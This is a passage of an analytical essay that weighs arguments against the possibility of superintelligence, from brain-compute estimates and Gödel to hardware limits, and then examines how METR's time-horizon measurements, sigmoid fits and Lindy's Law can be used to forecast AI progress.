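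In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to match the human brain. His estimates based on how neurons and synapses work ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a forum post that starts from Carlsmith's method, treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a human-level AI would require.

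An arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, then the brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second would mean 10^18 erasures, and Landauer's limit would let a 20-watt machine do 7,000 times as much. If the brain does 10^17 operations a second, the machine could do 70 times as much. Physics allows a machine to outperform the brain on either estimate, but by how much depends heavily on the estimate, which nobody can check directly.

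A machine can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data center draws as much power as 50 million brains, but it doesn't do as much thinking, because today's chips are much less efficient. NVIDIA reports a record of 1,648 trillion operations a second per chip while training a large language model. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips, which together perform about 8 × 10^20 operations a second.

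| Operations per second to match one brain | Brains matched by one gigawatt of chips |
|---|---:|
| 10^13 | 80 million |
| 10^15 | 800,000 |
| 10^17 | 8,000 |
| 10^21 | about 1 |

These figures cover only hardware. Carlsmith's estimates assume the right software, which might be very hard to write, and without it a faster computer is no more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues note that simply giving brute-force search more computing power fails even in chess, where progress came from better ways of deciding what to search.

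Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, and computers use much of their energy moving it. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of slides by the computer scientist John Hennessy (2026), includes older figures of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching data from a separate memory chip. For a 64-bit number, that is roughly ten billion times Landauer's limit for each bit. That leaves a lot of room for improvement in principle, but engineers may never get close to the limit.

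Years before his essay, tim_dettmers wrote in forum comments that the brain packs in far more computation than any classical computer people could ever design, because silicon that dense would overheat. That may be true, but a data center can be much larger than a brain.

Learning can take little energy as well. A commenter on the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* points out that some human brains have become exceptionally able on at most three megawatt-hours of energy, about what a brain uses in 17 years. This figure leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that learns so well. Engineers who don't know what evolution built into the brain may have to repeat part of that process.

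### Gödel's theorem and machines that never err

The oldest mathematical argument against thinking machines uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that the statement is true, while a machine following the system's rules cannot prove it, so the mind is not a machine. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's argument and a later version by Penrose, and argues against both.

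The weak premise is that people can simply see that the statement is true. They can see this only if they know that the system is consistent. Otherwise, they can prove only that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, and a machine can prove that too. Nobody knows whether the rules that a human mathematician's brain follows are consistent, and mathematicians make mistakes.

A reader's comment under Newport's essay applies Gödel's theorem to superintelligence. The commenter defines a superintelligent machine as one that never makes a mistake and exceeds people in every area, including deciding the truth of all logical statements. No such machine can exist. But the commenter grants that a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people in most or all domains could outperform them at most economically valuable work, and only objects to calling it "superintelligence". The superintelligence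 argument requires a machine that is much better than people, but not a perfect one.

### Whether a computer can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most developed case for impossibility. According to Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses their argument into four steps:

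1. To build a general AI, engineers must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.
2. Human-level intelligence comes from a complex, dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.
4. Therefore general AI is impossible, at least on computers.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) describes several of the seven features that make a system fully complex. Such a system draws on a steady supply of energy, so it doesn't generally settle into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith's restatement, particularly emphasizes the lack of ergodic behavior. A process is ergodic if a long enough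 record of it reveals its lasting statistical pattern. If the pattern itself keeps changing, a program that learned from the past may fail in the future.

An advantage of this argument over many others is that it doesn't also rule out human intelligence, because a brain can be intelligent without anyone having a mathematical model of it.

The first step is the weakest, because an AI could be superintelligent without emulating a brain, as long as it does better than people at the tasks that matter. Stockfish, for example, outplays every grandmaster, though its programmers didn't model a human brain.

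Landgrebe and Smith could drop that step and argue about the environment instead. Simon's version of their argument allows for this, because a general AI would need adequate models of fully complex systems in either the brain or the environment. An AI running a company, for example, would have to deal with markets, which are among the most complex systems. But human managers don't have adequate mathematical models of markets either, and the AI only has to manage better than they do.

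The third step is also doubtful, because an approximate model is often good enough. Simon notes that finding exact solutions is intractable for most complex systems and even for simpler ones, such as three bodies attracting each other by gravity. Space agencies can still land probes on Mars by using approximations. The third step requires that approximations never be accurate enough for the purpose, which Simon calls an extremely ambitious claim to argue for. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. The comparison is awkward for them because computers forecast next Tuesday's weather far better than a person could by looking at the sky.

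An earlier version of the argument has already been tested. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that general AI is impossible because the behavior in human dialogues cannot be modeled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model. Since then, language models have learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith still say that AI cannot emulate the shifting intentions of people in a dialogue. If they mean that AI cannot produce the behavior, chatbots are strong evidence against them. They may instead mean that a chatbot has no real intentions behind its words, but that would not rule out a machine that predicts and steers the world better than anyone.

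Their claim is also weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one. Smith's statement in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) supports that reading. He says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The 2026 restatement calls the argument "a claim about the availability of models". Somebody could still make a revolutionary discovery, and by late 2026 AI systems were themselves proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

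### Whether human-like behavior is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the psychologist and computer scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that a machine could think like a human in principle, but they set out to prove that nobody can use machine learning to build one that does. A passage quoted in the discussion thread *AGI is far from inevitable* confirms that they mean only this kind of AI engineering.

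In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has every possible learning method and perfect data. She can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation paired with what a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance. The theorem is that no method can reliably find such a program in a feasible amount of time, meaning time that doesn't grow extremely fast as the situations get larger.

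The proof compares Ingenia's task with one that computer scientists already believe to be intractable. In that task, someone is given examples and told that either a short program predicts them all perfectly or no short program does better than guessing. They must work out which is true. If Ingenia had a fast method, it would solve this problem too. She could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a short program must predict the examples perfectly. So if the older problem has no fast solution, as computer scientists believe, Ingenia's method can't exist.

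The theorem assumes that certain hard problems have no fast solution, even for programs that use random numbers. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, among recent work by AI systems. Even if one of these refutations is correct, the weaker assumption could still be true. The proof also has a much bigger problem.

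*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof assumes, without justification, that human behavior could be as hard to learn as the worst case. The theorem is that no method works on every possible source of examples, but Ingenia needs a method that works on only one source, people.

Some rules are much harder to learn than others. Imagine a machine with one lamp and 100 switches, which can be set in about 1.3 × 10^30 ways. If the lamp lights whenever most switches are on, a learner can pick up the rule from a modest number of examples. If a cipher with a secret key controls the lamp, a short program can still predict it perfectly, but finding that program means breaking the cipher. A theorem about all possible lamps has to cover the cipher, but it doesn't show which kind of lamp a learner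 faces.

Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and showing that such behavior is hard to learn. The proof would also have to account for a learning system's inductive biases, meaning the patterns it finds more easily than others, because a language model could be very bad at learning ciphers and still learn human behavior well.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, observes that results in computational complexity mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without bound. Genewein and colleagues say that such bounds often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing. Language models respond appropriately to new situations much more often than chance, which is evidence that learning human behavior isn't the worst case. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to be human-like, so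 a proof that learning human cognition is intractable would not rule out learning to design weapons or break into networks.

### Whether computers have stopped improving

Dettmers's essay is the best-known argument from hardware, and he calls superintelligence "a fantasy". He starts from the premise that computation is physical. A chip has to bring distant information together before it can use it, and the time and energy this takes rise quickly with distance. That is why a chip's larger memory caches are slower than its small ones, even when both are made with the same technology. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes less time and energy, but memory access takes more relative to arithmetic, until a chip can do far more arithmetic than its memory can supply with data.

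Dettmers's second principle is that linear progress needs exponential resources. If each equal step of improvement needs ten times the resources of the last, the fourth step needs a thousand times as much as the first. For years this didn't stop AI, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, were also improving exponentially, and the two trends roughly canceled out. He says this ended around 2018, when GPUs reached their best performance for the money. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number. He thinks these are nearly used up and that better ways of linking chips together will run out in 2026 or 2027, which would leave one or two years of scaling.

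He argues that a superintelligence would not escape. It would also need exponential resources to improve itself and would find little to improve, because he considers GPUs and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, already close to physically optimal. In his view, it could fill gaps in what AI can do but would not extend the frontier.

Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego and the company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, that chips answering users' requests often use less than 10%, and that better software could recover much of the rest. Fu also argued that existing models lag behind what current hardware allows, because companies trained them on older chips and the effect of clusters of more than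 100,000 new chips was not yet visible.

Fu's first point weakens Dettmers's argument less than it seems to. Going from 20% to full use is a one-time, fivefold gain. The starting figure may also be too low. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculates about 37% for one of the models that the company's summary gives as an example, which leaves less than a threefold gain. If each step takes far more resources than the last, as Dettmers says, neither gain would be enough for many steps. Fu does show that the limit is further away than Dettmers says.

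NVIDIA's training record is better evidence against the claim that GPUs no longer improve. The company says its new system matches the previous generation's performance on the same training job with a fraction of the hardware. But the figure comes from NVIDIA itself, and Dettmers could answer that some of the gain came from one of the features he considers one-time improvements.

The bigger weakness is the step from "GPUs are near their limit" to "superintelligence is a fantasy". A limit on GPUs doesn't limit all computing hardware, and a reader commenting on Dettmers's essay asks why he ignores analog hardware such as memristors, which store information as electrical resistance. Dettmers's own forum comments strengthen this objection. If a 20-watt brain packs in far more computation than any silicon chip, physics allows much better computers than GPUs, whether or not people can manufacture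 them.

AI can also improve without better chips. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of three to six each year. Dettmers expects this progress to slow too, because new ideas in a crowded field tend to resemble old ones. He may be right, but he is describing a tendency in research, not a physical limit. His claim that the transformer is close to optimal is harder to believe, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs.

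Dettmers's conclusion also depends partly on his definition. He says that true general AI would have to do physical jobs, and he expects robots to make little difference because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. For the superintelligence argument to hold, a machine must be able to act on the world, perhaps through people, but it need not do physical jobs itself.

Dettmers still thinks AI is useful. When he debated Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both men urged listeners to use AI agents in their own work. Dettmers has since disclosed that an AI model wrote more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. His case is best read as a forecast that progress will slow soon, which depends more on limits on data, power and money than on Landauer's limit.

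### What "no idea how" rules out

Newport's objection is about methods. He says that simply scaling up large language models won't be nearly enough, and he dismisses the labs' reply that their models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. But in the same essay he insists that AI is not the same thing as language models, and gives as examples the programs that beat people at games and predict the shapes of proteins. So even if language models can't lead to superintelligence, his own account leaves other routes open.

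Not knowing how to build something usually means having no design for it. Lacking a design is a serious obstacle to building a bridge, but it has mattered less in AI. Nobody had a design for a program that could write a legal brief or debug unfamiliar software. Engineers trained a large network to predict text, trained it further on tasks, and found that it could do both. They still can't fully explain how. This shows that people can build a capable system before they understand it, but not that more training will produce superintelligence.

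Genewein and colleagues see a resemblance between AIXI, which combines a universal predictor with a planner, and today's systems, which learn to predict vast amounts of text and then learn to plan and act. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. But they call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and say that today's models have clear weaknesses in learning continually, handling very long tasks and planning robustly. They give a more useful answer than "no idea", because they name what researchers would have to fix.

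One of Newport's readers objects that the fixes are arriving quickly. According to this commenter, the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another reader answers that benchmarks test well-contained knowledge, not raw intelligence. Alexander has a different reply, according to a comment on Astral Codex Ten that summarizes it. He argues that the labs are content to scale for now, but if scaling stops working, they can all look for a new approach at the same time. That search could take a long time, and money could run out first.

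Newport admits that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, and this is no evidence for or against its possibility. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that technology nobody has built gives no rational basis for concern, but even if that is true, it doesn't show that the technology is impossible. Newport says that "many, many" innovations are missing, which could mean five years of work or fifty. To show that superintelligence is far off, he needs to say which innovations are missing and how fast researchers have been making innovations of that kind.

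## How to test a forecast that AI progress will continue or stop

Anyone who accepts or denies the trajectory claim is making a forecast about AI progress. Either side can support its forecast by measuring past progress and extending the trend, or by working out what has driven that progress and how long those causes can last.

Most arguments from the trend rely on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

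### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on an ordinary benchmark stop at 100%, so they can't show whether progress is exponential. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the time a task takes a person, a scale with no upper limit.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data files from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a trading simulation run 30 times faster on graphics processors takes eight hours.

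The researchers then timed skilled professionals as they attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Next, each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

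probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

This formula has the same form as Epoch AI's for benchmark scores. Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the system's time horizon, and β is the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that systems succeed 80% of the time at a task length four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, a system with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

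The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log h = a + b × release date

If log h rises in a straight line over time, h grows exponentially, with a doubling time of (log 2)/b. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025.

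A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems usually finish these several times faster. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't even on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always solved a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

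The human times also come from people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An AI with a two-hour horizon may therefore be doing what an experienced employee does in well under half an hour.

### Why the doubling time keeps changing

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 of the systems. The growth rate depends heavily on which years the trend line covers.

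| Source | Systems covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | Recent systems | 3.6 months | 10 times |

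Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. Other choices affect the growth rate less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error in those estimates could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

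Early in 2026 METR started to run out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails, and the newest systems failed very few. Of the 228 tasks, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts this length at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. On May 8 METR added the last point on the original plot, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

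The plot stopped because the test was too easy, so its end doesn't show whether AI had stopped improving. METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week.

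These results are a first test of forecasts that extended the trend line, and so far those forecasts have been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for some acceleration, she predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The result was a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of her range. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is now about two doublings away. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027. Even at the original 207 days per doubling, it would do so in early 2028, before the projected range.

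### A sigmoid with its bend in June 2025

The best-known attempt to show that progress is already slowing is Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which appeared in February. They took METR's horizons for 15 systems that had been the best of their time and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

In this formula, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The best fit put the inflection point on June 6, 2025, so growth had been slowing for eight months. The sigmoid's mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and the measurements, was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential.

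The comparison is weak because Ge and colleagues scored both curves on the same 15 points they had fitted them to, and the sigmoid has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two. An extra adjustable number nearly always lets a curve pass closer to the points it was fitted to, but that doesn't show which curve will be closer to the next point.

The choice of units matters even more. The errors are in plain minutes, so the exponential typically missed by about 18 minutes and the sigmoid by about 5. But METR fitted its line to logarithms, where a prediction that is double the true value counts the same for every system. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds when the true figure is 2, the error is tenfold but adds only 0.09 to the total of squared errors in minutes. Predicting 160 minutes for a system that manages 170 is only 6% off but adds 100. Scoring in minutes therefore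 tests the curves almost entirely on the last few systems, and METR did not fit its line for that purpose.

The same paper also shows how much the fitting method matters. Ge and colleagues tried a more flexible exponential model, with separate terms for a system's basic ability and for its reasoning, which is training to work through a problem step by step. With the reasoning term close to zero, this model can copy METR's curve, so it should be able to fit about as well. Its error was 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they had fitted it to successes and failures on the tasks instead of to the horizons. They acknowledge that such comparisons are not fair. They offer their sigmoid as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and do not claim to have proved that a plateau is coming.

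METR declines to fit a sigmoid because its early part looks just like an exponential. These three invented cases have the same one-hour horizon today and the same early growth rate, but different ceilings.

| Time, in early doubling times | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 ago | 1.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 1 ago | 30.2 minutes | 30.0 minutes | 30.0 minutes |
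| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 5 ahead | 24 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| 10 ahead | 91 hours | 929 hours | 1,024 hours |

The three histories differ by at most about 1%, while METR's estimates for single systems can easily be wrong by a factor of two. No fitting method could tell them apart today, though the three histories lead to very different futures. Forecasters can detect a ceiling from the data only once growth has visibly slowed.

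Ge and colleagues thought that progress had passed its inflection point around June 2025, when METR's time horizons were a little over an hour and a half. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling would be between three and four hours. METR had already published a higher estimate in December 2025, of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though its confidence interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, reproduces a chart of the miss and gives it first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame". By November the best horizon was about ten times the ceiling.

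The paper also contains a more careful forecast, which this miss didn't refute. It multiplies one sigmoid for basic ability, with an inflection point in November 2024, by another for reasoning, with an inflection point in June 2026. Their product stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. The week-long horizon reported in November counts against this forecast too, because it is about double what even the long-run exponential implied.

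### Growth built from several sigmoids

Ge and colleagues' theorem has held up better than their curves. It describes progress as the product of k technologies, each of which follows its own sigmoid:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ is the standard sigmoid and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between one technology's inflection point and the next. Before any technology has matured, f grows in proportion to e^(kx). The growth rate drops by about one as each technology levels off, so with four technologies it goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and then 0. Once the last one has matured, f stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

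Growth can therefore look roughly exponential for a long time even though each technology behind it eventually stops improving. According to Astral Codex Ten, the airspeed record rose this way through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. Then nobody found the next generation worth paying for, and the record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometers an hour ever since.

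In the theorem, though, the doubling time gets longer as technologies mature. With four technologies, it is four times as long in the last stage of growth as in the first. METR's doubling time has become shorter, which can happen if new technologies arrive faster than the old ones reach their limits, or if the new ones are more powerful. Under the theorem, a critic has to show that one method has reached its limits and also argue that no successor of similar size is coming. Ge and colleagues say that their data can't settle whether one is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the technology.

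### What "exponential" means when the unit is human time

The word "exponential" describes growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but people often take it to describe growth in intelligence. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyze METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and show how far task length can diverge from intelligence.

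METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

In this version, p is the probability of success, α is the system's ability, and f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. METR's version is the special case where f is a straight line. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes.

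A system that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a system that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. When Nguyen and Fithian hid some of the tasks and predicted the results, their formula did better than METR's approach on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and the strongest systems' estimated horizons barely changed.

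They also plotted the ability α directly. After they stretched its scale to match, the plot was almost identical to METR's plot of horizons, which has a logarithmic axis. So the same data show exponential growth in the length of tasks and roughly linear growth in ability. Both descriptions are correct, and Brock's warning about treating intelligence as a quantity applies here, because nothing in the data makes either scale the true one. A proponent therefore can't use the plot to show that AI is becoming smarter at an ever faster rate, but a critic gains little from calling the growth linear if each equal step in ability doubles the length of the projects an AI can finish.

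The same problem affects forecasts of a slowdown, because nobody knows the shape of f for tasks that take weeks or months. If f has another flat stretch there, a small improvement could raise horizons from a week to several months, but if it becomes steep, horizons could stall even while AI systems keep improving at the same rate. A bend in METR's plot could therefore reflect either the tasks or a change in how fast AI is improving.

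### Test tasks and ordinary work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's plot with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% reliability, the forecasts gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's.

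Differences in measurement explain some of that gap. METR measures a task by how long it takes a newcomer, and the same work can look 5 to 18 times shorter if a company measures it by how long its experienced staff take. Naam also estimated METR horizons for these systems from a general capability index, because METR hadn't measured them directly. But even a factor of 18 is well short of 33, so the gap is probably partly real.

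A gap of this kind delays a forecast without refuting it. If performance on ordinary work lags by a factor of 40 but improves at the same rate, it is a little over five doublings behind. That is about 19 months at the recent pace, or three years at the pace first reported. Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. That slower growth would matter more than the gap if it lasts. Four months is a short record, but it is the right kind of evidence because it covers the growth rate on work that people need done.

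METR found a similar divide in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, which require judgment. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In the other, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that companies now train their systems largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was a good one.

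METR's plot is good evidence that AI will soon complete month-long programming projects. But superintelligence requires every important ability, including judgment, so its arrival depends on the one that improves most slowly. A proponent who extends the plot to superintelligence therefore needs a separate argument that judgment will improve enough too, either because it improves along with everything else or because companies will find a way to train it.

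### A default for a trend that nobody can explain

People who don't know why a trend exists can still roughly estimate how long it will last. Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will go on for about as long as it already has. Its example is a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be an extraordinary coincidence if the last one was 100,000 years ago.

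Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The calculation assumes that he wrote at a random moment in the trend's life, so the fraction of its life that had passed, u, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The trend's whole life is 7/u years. For it to end within two more years, 7/u must be less than 9, so u must be more than 7/9. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%.

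More generally, the chance that the trend lasts at least another r years is 7/(7 + r). The median is seven more years, because the chance is one half when r is 7. Alexander also calls this the average, but under this assumption the mean is infinite. The trend has a 1% chance of lasting at least another 693 years and a 0.1% chance of lasting at least another 6,993. Each time the probability falls by a factor of ten, the number of years grows by about the same factor, so the rare long cases add to the average without limit.

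The range around the median is wide, with a one-in-four chance that the trend ends within two years and four months and a one-in-four chance that it lasts more than 21 years. Any change in the trend's shape counts as an end, so the 22% includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

The result depends on when the trend began, which the two sides dispute. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, which lowers the chance of an end within two years to 18%. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. That technology was 20 months old when Alexander wrote, so the same rule gives it a 55% chance of ending within two years. Someone who expects an imminent slowdown can also use Lindy's Law, by applying it to the latest technology instead of the whole field.

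The default also assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. People start arguing about a trend when it has become dramatic, which may happen more often late in its life. Alexander's other examples are forecasts that repeatedly and wrongly predicted a trend would flatten, including United Nations forecasts of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power. He chose them because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The default is useful mainly as a check on confidence. Someone who is 90% sure that progress will stop within two years is claiming to know something beyond the trend's age.

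### Forecasting from causes

Better knowledge would have to come from studying the causes of progress. Forecasters can predict the end of an epidemic because they know how fast the infection spreads and how many people are left to catch it. The nearest equivalents for AI are chips, electric power, data, money and the algorithms that turn computing power into ability. A forecaster has to say how fast each one is growing, what limits it, and how far the others can make up for a shortage of it.

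Chips and power are the easiest inputs to AI progress to count. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei's site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. A forecaster who looked only at China's power supply would badly overestimate what China can train.

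Training the best systems takes less computing power than many forecasters assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The one-gigawatt data center in the earlier calculation, which used NVIDIA's figures, could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. Companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, but individual training runs are evidently not yet close to the largest the hardware allows.

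Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI ability to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues, who devised Epoch AI's capability index, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a company's computing power also grows fourfold a year, its effective computing power grows 24-fold a year and increases a thousandfold in about two years and two months. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, better algorithms alone would take just under four years to produce the same increase. On these figures, progress would slow by less than half.

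That calculation may be too generous in assuming that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without new chips. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If Kaplan is right on both points, a chip shortage would affect the next system only a little and later ones more. A forecast also has to account for AI systems doing some of the research.

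Data is harder to model. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when old sources run short, and that nobody knows how long they can continue. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a system can generate its own practice attempts wherever a computer can check them, so the supply is large for programming and mathematics but small for the kinds of judgment that METR tested in November. Treating data as a single quantity in a forecast hides this difference.

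For funding to continue, investors have to believe that more capable systems will pay for themselves. Falling prices help by making AI worth using for more jobs. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In the 18 months after January 2025, the cost of getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to less than 0.05 cents. But when prices fall, companies have to sell far more answers to earn the same revenue, so falling prices alone don't show that investors will keep paying for larger data centers.

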